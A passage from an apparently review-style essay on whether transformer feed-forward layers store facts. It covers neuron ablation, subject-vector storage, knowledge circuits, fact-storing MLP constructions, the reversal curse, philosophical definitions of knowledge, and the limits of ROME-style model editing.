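This result is surprising because an attribution score is equivalent to an ablation result, so removing a neuron with a high positive score should do harm. The more likely explanation is that Balogh ranked neurons by absolute score, which would include neurons that strongly oppose the answer, whereas Dai and colleagues kept only those with high positive scores. It is also possible that removing twenty neurons together has a different effect from removing each one alone. If the ranking is the explanation, the experiment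 shows that many influential neurons in this layer work against factual answers, but it doesn't test the kind of neurons that Dai and colleagues selected.

Another experiment avoids this problem because it does not rely on attribution. Balogh took 160 prompts with a missing word, added up the contributions of the 3,000 undescribed neurons, and ranked the vocabulary by how strongly the sum promoted each entry. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of these answers had hardly any alternatives, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". None of the 15 capital cities reached the top ten. Paris ranked 6,092nd, although it was fifth in the baseline prediction, so most of its support must have come from elsewhere in the model.

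However, the median correct answer ranked about 1,900th in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A layer with no information about the answers would give a median rank near 25,000. The layer therefore favours the correct answers as a group, but much too weakly to produce them by itself. For capitals the median rank was about 15,000, and for the languages of countries it was no better than chance.

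These experiments are good evidence that one layer of one small model does not store facts, but that evidence doesn't extend to the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues located and edited facts. Balogh surveyed the other eleven layers, found no comparable structure, and accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a network may promote the right attribute before the model has formed a prediction. This concession weakens Balogh's claim that ROME changes routing and not facts, because ROME edits middle layers. Balogh worked alone, used only encyclopedia text, and predicted, but did not test, that larger models have the same structure in their last layer.

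### Facts in the subject's vector

If feed-forward layers only select information, the facts must be stored elsewhere. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that they could be stored in the subject's vector. They study a simplified task with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Under each relation, every subject gets a different one of $N$ possible answers, assigned at random so that the model can't guess. A single-layer transformer receives a subject and a relation and must produce the answer.

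In their solution, the subject's vector contains a short code for the answer to every relation, and the feed-forward network deletes every code except the one for the relation in the question. Suppose the vector for France is $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, where the first two entries encode its capital and the last two its language. Attention adds the relation's vector to the subject's. For the relation "capital", the relation's vector can be $(0, 0, -5, -5)$, which makes the sum $(1, 0, -5, -4)$. ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero, leaving $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which contains only the code for the capital. The same weights work for every country and contain no information specific to France.

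Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works when the vectors have $6R\log N + 1$ entries and the network's width, meaning its number of neurons per layer, is of the order of $R \log N$. They contrast it with a lookup table, in which the vectors contain only enough to identify the subject and the relation, and the network matches each pair to its answer. That requires a width of the order of $N \cdot R$. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, and leaving out constant factors, the two designs compare as follows (logarithms are to base 2, so $\log N = 12$):

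| | Selector | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in each subject's vector | 192 | 16 |
| Neurons in the network | 192 | 65,536 |
| Numbers in the table of subject vectors | 786,432 | 65,536 |
| Weights in one matrix of the network | 36,864 | 1,048,576 |

If the number of subjects doubles, the selector needs 16 more neurons, while the lookup table needs 65,536 more. But Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the total number of parameters is similar in both designs. The selector moves the facts out of the feed-forward weights and into the table of subject vectors, which the model needs in any case. Reading a row of a table also takes less computation than running a wide network.

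They also prove that sixteen attention heads, one per relation, could replace the feed-forward network as the selector if the vectors were slightly longer. So even if the subject's vector holds the facts, it doesn't follow that feed-forward layers are there to select among them.

A proof that such a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With 16 relations, the models learned every fact once the vectors had 128 entries. The researchers then fixed the subject vectors at random values in a second set of models, which forced the facts into the other weights. These models also learned every fact, but only with vectors of 512 entries, which also made their feed-forward layers larger. The comparison partly supports both sides. A transformer can store facts in its attention and feed-forward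 weights when the subject vectors are fixed, but it uses the subject vectors when they are trained too.

The strongest evidence for selection comes from giving a trained network facts it has never seen. The researchers froze the whole model except the subject vectors and assigned new random answers to every subject. They knew from the trained model how a subject's vector encoded each relation's answer, so they calculated new vectors that encoded the new answers in the same way. The frozen network then correctly answered questions about many of the new facts without further training. A lookup table couldn't do this, because its weights would still contain the old subject-answer pairs. When the researchers repeated the procedure on models trained with fixed random vectors, accuracy was close to chance.

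The mistakes of models that are too small for the task fit the same explanation. A model with 48-entry vectors answered 59% of questions correctly, and in 84% of its errors it gave an answer that matched the right subject but the wrong relation, like giving France's language when asked for its capital. If errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind. In a model with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy, 39% were.

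### From the small model to pretrained ones

In real models, unlike this one, a name like "Space Needle" consists of several tokens, so no single row of the embedding table can hold everything the model associates with it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the combined vector may form in later layers. They looked for it in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, using people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages as subjects.

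For each relation, they trained a linear map to predict the answer's output vector from the model's vector at the last token of the subject's name. They then tested the map on other subjects and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average score over the models ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the right token came first 53% to 55% of the time in three models. Always guessing the relation's most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time.

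The subject's vector thus contains a good deal of information about the answers in a form that a simple selector could use. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and they didn't test whether the later feed-forward layers of these models act as selectors. Some of the relations, such as a person's gender or main language, can also be partly guessed from the name. That may be partly why the score for people was already 0.44 at the embedding, before any layer had processed the name.

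The increase from 0.44 to 0.69 is harder to explain under the selection view. The best layers were between half and four fifths of the way through the network, so earlier layers must add information about the subject as they process its name. Geva and colleagues found that zeroing early feed-forward outputs removed most of the attributes from the subject's vector. If the same holds in these models, feed-forward layers help produce the vector, and a selector in the upper layers would depend on a store in lower layers.

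### Recall as a circuit

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the knowledge neuron thesis is too simple, and cited Niu and colleagues among their reasons. They mapped the connections that the model uses to produce a fact, instead of searching for the place where the fact is stored. They treated every attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium as a node in a graph. Then they cut one connection at a time, by setting what passes along it to zero, and restored it only if the log-probability of the right answer fell by more than a chosen threshold.

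The resulting circuits contained less than 10% of the graph. On the facts the researchers had used to find them, the circuits ranked the right answer among their top ten tokens 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the whole model. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits scored 47% and the whole model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

Results varied widely around these averages. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the score on new facts fell from 93% to 13%. For the languages of countries, it rose from 16% to 75%. Yao and colleagues attribute this rise to removing noise from other components. The circuit may instead promote the names of languages in general. There are few common languages, so the right one would then often be in the top ten. Neither the circuit nor the whole model got any of the new capitals right.

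In one traced example, the prompt is "The official language of France is". One attention head in the fifteenth block attends to "language" and writes related words to the residual stream. Another head in the same block attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The feed-forward layer of the eighteenth block receives the output of both heads, and after that layer "French" is the top token. Heads in later blocks strengthen the answer.

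This is close to what the selection view predicts, because attention delivers the answer and the feed-forward layer raises it to first place. But the head must have read "French" from the vector at "France", and the example doesn't show which component put it there. The graph also treats each feed-forward layer as a single node, so it can show that a layer matters for an answer, but not whether the layer stores the answer or only strengthens it.

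Yao and colleagues also traced a mistake the model made when asked for the official currency of Malaysia. By the middle layers, the stream contained both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian", but an attention head in the sixteenth layer extracted "Malaysian", and later layers did not fully correct this. A model can therefore give a wrong answer because it fails to select the right one, even when the right one is available, so its answers are not a reliable record of what it stores.

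Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. When the prompt is about which country the Colosseum is in, each mechanism adds some support for Italy, and the combined support makes it the model's answer. On this account, neither attention nor the feed-forward layers supply the answer alone.

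### How many facts a feed-forward layer can hold

The storage side can grant that facts may be in embeddings and still argue that feed-forward layers are well suited to holding them. A group based mainly at Stanford has tried to show this by building such layers directly. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, begin with a definition. A set of facts assigns one value vector to each key vector. A network $g$ stores the set if, for every key $k_i$ with right value $v_{f(i)}$,

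$$g(k_i) \cdot v_{f(i)} > g(k_i) \cdot v_j \quad \text{for every other value } v_j .$$

This means the right value always gets the highest score. A network that returns "Ottawa" for Canada stores the fact by this definition, regardless of how it answers the reversed question.

Counting the possible sets of facts gives a minimum size for any such network. With $F$ keys and $V$ possible values, there are $V^F$ different sets of facts, so distinguishing them takes $F \log_2 V$ bits. The example with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations has 65,536 facts, each with 4,096 possible answers. Each fact takes 12 bits, so storing them all takes 786,432 bits, whether in embeddings, attention or feed-forward layers. If each weight can hold a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as $F \log V$. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies that found trained language models storing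 facts at this best possible rate.

It is hard to explain how a feed-forward layer could be so efficient. A simple design produces the full value vector for each key, which takes about $d$ weights per fact, where $d$ is the length of the vector. Dugan and colleagues use fewer weights by having the network produce a short code, of length on the order of $\log V$, which a single linear map then expands into a full vector. A random linear map is good enough, because random projections approximately preserve the angles between vectors, so the right value still scores highest. For well-separated values, the number of weights in this design grows at the minimum possible rate. The design needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier construction, but about 20 times more than networks trained in the ordinary way.

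*MLPs are Hebbians*, a successor paper by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), addresses the noise that attention adds inside a transformer. Attention mixes some information from other tokens into the stored key, so the right value must outscore the others by enough that the noise does not change the result. To study this margin, Garcia and colleagues built a gated feed-forward layer without training it. Its input weights are random, and its output matrix is a Hebbian memory, which is a sum with one term for each fact. Each term is the fact's value multiplied by the pattern of activations that its key produces.

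When a key arrives, the layer returns every stored value, weighted by how similar its key is to the one that arrived. The right value gets a weight close to 1. All the others get small weights that act as noise, which increases with the number of facts. If the vectors point in random directions and the layer has $m$ neurons, the smallest margin satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C \sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

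where $C$ is a constant. The layer stores every fact if the right-hand side is positive, which requires $md > C^2 F \log F$. Since each of the layer's matrices has about $md$ weights, the size of the layer grows as $F \log F$. This is the best possible rate when there are as many values as facts. In their experiments, an improved version of the construction needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network, and at most three times as many when both were inside a transformer.

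These results show that a feed-forward layer can hold enough facts to matter, which refutes one possible objection to the storage view. They also provide a working example of storage spread over many neurons, since a Hebbian memory stores each fact across its whole output matrix. Removing a single neuron would change every answer slightly, and a search for a few neurons per fact would fail even though the layer's builders know the facts are there.

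Garcia and colleagues also changed facts by replacing the whole layer. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen feed-forward layer that stored books' authors, then swapped in another layer with some authors changed. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines reliability, generality and locality, and its perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods they tested, scored 0.550.

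The experiment with books did the reverse of the swap by Ravfogel and colleagues, who kept the network and changed the subject vectors. Both swaps moved the facts because each changed the part of the model that contained them. In the experiment with books, the researchers had put the facts in the feed-forward layer, so the swap can't show where training would have put them. Ravfogel and colleagues did not fix the location in advance, and training put the facts in the vectors, but each of their subjects was a single token with its own vector.

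### Looking up athletes

Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* (2023) examined how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, a task for which single-token vectors can't be enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, whose names have two tokens each, both play basketball, but the model shouldn't conclude that anyone called Michael Duncan does. If the model just added up what it associates with each first name and surname, "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" together would be associated with basketball as strongly as the two real players together, so recognising the right combinations takes a nonlinear step.

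The researchers found that five early feed-forward layers were enough for this step. They fed those layers the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, with no further attention, and read off the sport from the output. This reduced model gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The feed-forward weights are the only plausible source in this part of the model for the information about who plays which sport. This is probably the best evidence in a real language model that feed-forward layers look up facts and don't merely amplify them.

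It is much less clear how the layers do this. One hypothesis was that individual neurons each respond to a full name and output every fact the model has about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The researchers ablated each neuron in the five layers separately and compared the effects on nine facts about him. Neurons that mattered for one fact were hardly more likely to matter for another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, two facts whose answers are both years. Cutting the connections between the five layers reduced accuracy, so the layers build on one another's output.

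A second hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, and later layers look up the code. This fared somewhat better, since the layers did break up the additive structure of the names, as scrambling would. But pure scrambling would treat famous and invented names alike, whereas the layers produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes. Information about the sport also appeared gradually, with no sharp change from scrambling to lookup. The researchers think they mostly failed to explain the mechanism, which is spread over many neurons in several layers. However, later work suggests that a single neuron can trigger recall for some well-known people and places.

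They did find one neuron that fires more for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss, a measure of error, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players. The neuron's input and output vectors point in similar directions, so it partly amplifies baseball information already in the stream, which is the role Balogh describes. But when the researchers removed those directions from its input weights, it still distinguished baseball players from others nearly as well. It therefore seems to add information as well as amplify it. Even this neuron responds to text unrelated to baseball, such as "goal" in "football goalkeeping" and "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

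### Giving a model more memory

Researchers can also test what feed-forward layers are good for by adding new weights to different parts of a model and seeing where they help most with facts. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple did this in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026). They sorted about three billion web documents into nested clusters by topic and gave each cluster its own block of extra weights. When the model processes a text, a separate program finds the matching clusters and attaches only their blocks. A chemistry block therefore learns mainly from chemistry texts, and training on unrelated material doesn't overwrite what it has learned.

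The researchers tried several kinds of block on a frozen model with 160 million parameters. Some blocks adjusted the existing weights of attention or feed-forward layers, some supplied extra keys and values for attention to read, and some added new neurons to the feed-forward layers. The new feed-forward neurons worked best on questions that require specific knowledge, at every size tested.

With further training of the whole model, these neurons raised its score on such questions from 34.1% to 40.3%. Some of the gain came from the extra training and the larger model, so a fairer comparison is with a general-purpose block of the same size, used for every topic, which scored 35.7%. On questions of common knowledge, the topic blocks scored less than one point higher than the general-purpose block (48.7% against 47.9%). The added neurons therefore mostly contribute specific information about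 their topic rather than a general improvement in the use of language.

The design assigns facts about a topic to certain weights in advance, so it can't show how an ordinary model distributes them. It does show that the model depends on those weights once the facts are there. Pouransari and colleagues tested a 410-million-parameter model on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements, and it got 70% right. When they blocked the best-matching sixteenth of its memory, accuracy fell to 20%.

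## What would count as storing knowledge

Part of the dispute over whether feed-forward layers store knowledge is about what "knowledge" means. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked part of a model's added memory, the model could no longer give the atomic numbers of most elements. Niu and colleagues could accept this result and still deny that the blocked part held knowledge, because they don't count right answers alone as knowledge.

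Storing a fact also differs from knowing it. A printed atlas stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada but doesn't know it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes two views of language models that match this distinction. In the first, a model is like a database, a passive container whose contradictions are the fault of the people who built it, while in the second it is like an agent, whose beliefs should fit together. Developers train models to be truthful and consistent, but nobody knows how far this training turns a container into something with beliefs. The knowledge neuron thesis is mainly a claim about a container, whereas Niu and colleagues apply tests that suit an agent.

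### From right answers to coherent beliefs

The least demanding standard is that a model completes a single sentence correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this standard to Petroni and colleagues (2019), who credited a model with knowing a fact if it could complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model might answer "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the question is worded more awkwardly, so a stricter standard requires the same answer to every paraphrase. Fierro and colleagues point out that research on model editing mixes the two standards. Researchers take one right answer as proof that a model knows a fact, then test their edits on paraphrases, so the new fact has to pass a harder test than the old one did.

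Philosophers generally require more than this, though they disagree about what. Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for a language model. They tried three of the definitions on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the fact that platypuses are mammals as an example.

| Knowledge is… | What a language model would need | Does Llama 3 know it? |
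|---|---|---|
| True, coherent belief | High confidence in the fact and everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | No |
| Justified true belief | High confidence, plus a sound rationale or a source in the training data | Yes |
| True belief that supports correct predictions | Being right, most of the time, about the relevant consequences | Yes |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue | A belief that results only from aiming at the truth | Not tested |
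| A basic state that has no simpler parts | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not tested |

Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that a platypus is not a mammal, which contradicts the first, so the model fails the definition that requires full coherence. It meets the definition about predictions because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. Plenty of people would give the same four answers, and we would still say that they know a platypus is a mammal, so full coherence is probably too strict a requirement.

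Justification and virtue concern how a belief came about. In a well-known kind of example, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it, so although he has a reason for his belief, he is right by luck. If a model gives the right place of death for Madame de Montesson only because "Madame" suggests France, it is right by luck in much the same way. Experiments that distinguish recall from guessing could therefore help show whether a model knows a fact, but they would have to follow the whole path from question to answer, not just one layer.

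Four of the five definitions also require the belief to be true, which can't be determined from the weights alone. After an edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, the layer holds an association of the same form as one with Ottawa. Under these four definitions, only the association with Ottawa could count as knowledge, because Ottawa is Canada's capital.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The definition based on virtue won agreement from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. The "knowledge bank" definition, which is the closest of the five to the storage view, did worst, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreeing. It is also the loosest translation from philosophy, since philosophers who treat knowledge as a basic state don't usually mean that it is stored in a bank. When asked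 whether language models know anything at present, 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists said yes. Two researchers who agree about how a model works can therefore disagree about whether it knows things, because they define knowledge differently.

### What else should change when one fact does

Niu and colleagues judge an edit partly by whether the model's other outputs reflect the consequences of the new fact. This makes editing a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs when it learns something new. According to one classical theory, the agent should keep its beliefs consistent and give up those that explain and inform the least. Hase and colleagues prefer the Bayesian theory, in which beliefs have probabilities and new evidence changes those probabilities by amounts that depend on what the agent already believed.

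Neither theory gives a simple list of consequences. Suppose a reliable source tells you that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and no accepted theory settles how probable each option should be. Edits also come without a source or context, whereas a person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and what had happened to the tower.

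These difficulties affect the symmetry test. In one version, Niu and colleagues change the capital of Canada to Rome, then require "Canada" to be more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". But the new statement doesn't mention Italy, so a rational agent might conclude that Rome is now the capital of both countries and have no reason to prefer "Canada". The other version is fairer because it makes Ottawa the capital of Italy. Rome then presumably isn't the capital, so "Ottawa" should be more probable than "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". The edited models failed both versions about equally often, so the flaw in the first version doesn't explain the failures.

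The large-scale synonym test has a more serious problem. In it, a philosopher who moves into linguistics is supposed to become a linguist instead, but someone can be both, and an ancient Greek such as Anaxagoras who studied language would probably still count as a philosopher. Niu and colleagues also pair the field of aviation with the occupation of pilot, though many people who work in aviation are not pilots. Hase and colleagues make a similar complaint about CounterFact, which gives "actor" as the answer for Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13. The synonym test therefore measures whether an edit supports a plausible inference, not whether the edit still holds when a word is replaced by its synonym.

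Hase and colleagues generated artificial data so that they could calculate the correct probabilities after an edit. The data consisted of sentences about people and places with known dependencies. For example, a degree from an architecture school makes it likely, but not certain, that someone is an architect. They trained a language model on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's, which they treated as correct.

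### Replacing a term with its equivalent

The toothache example does involve synonyms, and it relies on the principle of substitution *salva veritate*, Latin for "with the truth preserved". On a definition that goes back to Leibniz, two terms are equivalent if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" are equivalent, and dentists treat a toothache, then dentists treat tooth pain. Niu and colleagues name the principle only when they discuss grammar, but their synonym criterion applies it to facts.

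The principle works for sentences about dentists but fails for sentences about what people know. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, yet a reader can know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did. Similarly, someone who has never seen the word "odontalgia" can know that dentists treat a toothache. An edit that doesn't carry over to "odontalgia" may therefore show only that the model doesn't connect that word with "toothache". The failure on "tooth pain" is harder to explain this way, because anyone who understands the phrase can see that it means a toothache.

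### Memories that run one way

Symmetry isn't a fair test of storage, because many ordinary stores hold facts in only one direction. A telephone directory maps names to numbers, and someone who has only a number must read the whole book to find the name. A feed-forward layer that maps Canada to Ottawa is even more limited, because the model can't scan its own weights, so one would expect the layer to fail to map Ottawa back to Canada.

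Training can produce one-way memories of this kind. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact always appeared in one order but in 30 different wordings. They then asked about the facts in new wordings, and these are the percentages of right answers for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters:

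| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then asked for the name from the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Neither larger models nor training on other facts in both orders helped. But when "A is B" appears in the prompt, a model can easily infer "B is A". The problem is therefore in what training leaves in the weights, not in the model's ability to reason about the fact.

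The effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Berglund and colleagues suspected that training GPT-4 not to reveal private information might explain the gap, but Llama models without that kind of training had the same gap.

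The model scored 96.7% on new wordings in the original order, so it had learned more than a fixed string of words. It still could not recall the facts in the reverse order, which shows that a model can meet the second standard while failing the third.

### When the reversal curse disappears

The usual explanation, given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that a model trained to predict the next token practises predicting B from A but never A from B. If this is right, other training methods should help, and they do. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, against 0% for Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on text with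 the word order reversed but names kept intact. They note that the problem otherwise persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare.

A stranger remedy is to add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that with these statements a model with a billion parameters answered 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none, without seeing any fact in reverse. They prove that this can work in a one-layer transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layer, and a simplified example shows why. Imagine a matrix with a column for each person in the question and a row for each possible answer, both in the order Alice, Bob. "Alice's husband is Bob" puts a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. Let $x$ be the entry that would lead from Bob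 back to Alice. Without and with the statements about names, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training tends towards the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values, a measure of simplicity. For the left matrix, the sum is $1 + |x|$, so training leaves $x$ at 0. For the right matrix, the sum is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ and 2 when $x = 1$, so training fills in the reverse direction by itself. In both matrices, the two directions occupy separate entries.

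Something similar may be true of larger models that pass reversal tests. For *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a large version of BERT to fill in blanks and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to restore passages from copies with blanks. BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for during training.

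They then compared the activations inside the feed-forward layers for a fact and its reverse. The two remained far apart, and a linear classifier could not detect a distinctive direction in the difference between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link. Because they measured activations at the position of the answer, they might also have missed a shared entry that operates earlier, at the subject's name, where Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects of feed-forward layers.

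The symmetry test is therefore a poor test of storage, because a model can fail it despite having a one-way store and can pass it by having two, one for each direction. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL correctly completed both "The capital of Canada is" and "Ottawa is the capital of", so by this criterion it knew the capital of Canada.

### One-way stores and token patterns

Niu and colleagues can reasonably reply that an entry that produces "Ottawa" after "the capital of Canada" but has no influence on what follows "Ottawa" is what they mean by a token expression pattern, and that calling it a one-way store of facts only renames it.

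Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, would say this leaves something out. They regard understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three grades of it. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents the same thing in the same way under many descriptions. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it has also learned how the things it represents are actually connected. Principled understanding requires a general rule that unifies many such facts.

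Beckmann and Queloz attribute most of the second grade to feed-forward layers. In their example, the layer's first matrix combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a single feature, and the nonlinearity removes weak activations. The second matrix then adds related features to the stream, perhaps the directions for San Francisco, "completed in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss", multiplied by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 respectively. These connections run one way, from the bridge to the city, and the account doesn't require a connection back.

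On this view, a stored fact differs from a token pattern in connecting concepts instead of words. There is good evidence that models represent concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. There is weaker evidence that feed-forward weights connect such features to form facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe their example as idealised, and one of the main studies they cite, by Geva and colleagues, found a mixture of associated words in the subject's vector. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models use crude word statistics alongside these mechanisms, so both descriptions could be true of the same layer.

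### Three senses of "localised"

The word "localised" causes similar confusion. It can mean that a simple classifier can recover a fact from the activations in one part of a model. It can also mean that interfering with that part changes the model's answer. Or it can mean that changing the weights in that part replaces the old answer without much damage elsewhere.

None of these criteria implies the others. When GPT-2 Medium gave "Malaysian" as the currency of Malaysia, the correct answer, "Ringgit", was readable in the residual stream but didn't control the output. Similarly, the layers that causal tracing identified as controlling an answer didn't match the best layers to edit.

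Niu and colleagues' evidence concerns control and editing, so it bears on whether one can find and replace a fact, not on whether the weights contain it. A more direct way to find out where information is located is to move a part of the model and see whether the facts move with it. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with subject vectors, and Garcia and colleagues did it with a feed-forward layer.

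### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

People could agree on the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about whether a one-way association counts as a fact, or whether a model must have coherent beliefs before it can know anything. These disagreements are about what the words "fact" and "know" mean, so people would do better to say which standard they are using.

Whether the two directions of a fact share any weights is an empirical question, not one about the meaning of words. Researchers could take a model that answers in both directions, damage the weights that matter for one, and check whether this impairs the other more than it impairs unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations but did not run this test. Where facts are located in pretrained models is also an open empirical question, because the clearest experiments that moved facts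 between models used small models built for the purpose.

The most important test is whether an entry responds to words or to what they refer to. If the same feed-forward weights supply "Ottawa" for "Canada", for the country's name in Chinese and for "the country north of the United States", they are hard to describe as a pattern of tokens, because the three expressions share almost no tokens. If each expression relies on different weights, the layer holds several associations that happen to give the same answer, and Niu and colleagues' description is better.

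## Whether editing a layer's weights changes a fact

ROME's success in changing answers gave the storage view its best evidence. If facts are stored in the layers that causal tracing identifies, editing a fact should work best in the layer identified for that fact. The edited model should also use the new fact as it uses its other facts, and the old fact should be gone. Later experiments have mostly contradicted these predictions.

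### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues compared them for each fact separately. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and recorded how much of the right answer's probability tracing restored around each feed-forward layer. Then they used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing one layer at a time and trying nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how far it moved the probability $p$ of the false answer towards 1:

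$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 10% to 91% scores 0.9.

At layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J with ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked, if anything, slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits in the usual range changed those facts too.

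Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and that adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. The 94.7% therefore probably comes mainly from failures in the last layer, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain.

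The conclusion also holds for editing methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They designed one of the goals to match tracing as closely as possible, by adding tracing's noise to the subject's name and editing the model to give the right answer anyway. Even for this goal, tracing added only about 3 points.

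### Why a working edit does not locate the fact

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh what all the others add. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes a later layer add 6 to the score of "Paris". If these are the only candidates, the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 95%, although the weights that supplied "Seattle" are unchanged. The edit would work equally well if attention had supplied "Seattle", or if ten layers had each contributed a little.

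One explanation Hase and colleagues suggest is that many layers could hold a given fact and only some do, but an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They also point out that reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so one would expect it to matter where information enters the residual stream. But ROME worked in almost every layer they tried, so a successful edit can't show which layers hold the fact.

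Hase and colleagues are pessimistic about using mechanism to guide editing, though they think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point. Niu and colleagues are more hopeful that an account of the whole circuit would help. Hase and colleagues' experiment can't settle this disagreement because it tested only localisation by layer, and Niu and colleagues offered no edit based on a full circuit to support their view.

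### How far an edit spreads

A model that has learned the Space Needle is in Paris should also place it in France. *Editing Large Language Models* introduced a measure called portability to test for this kind of transfer. One test replaces the subject's name with an alias. Another reverses the question, much like the symmetry test of Niu and colleagues. The third, called one-hop, requires combining the new fact with another fact, such as that Paris is in France.

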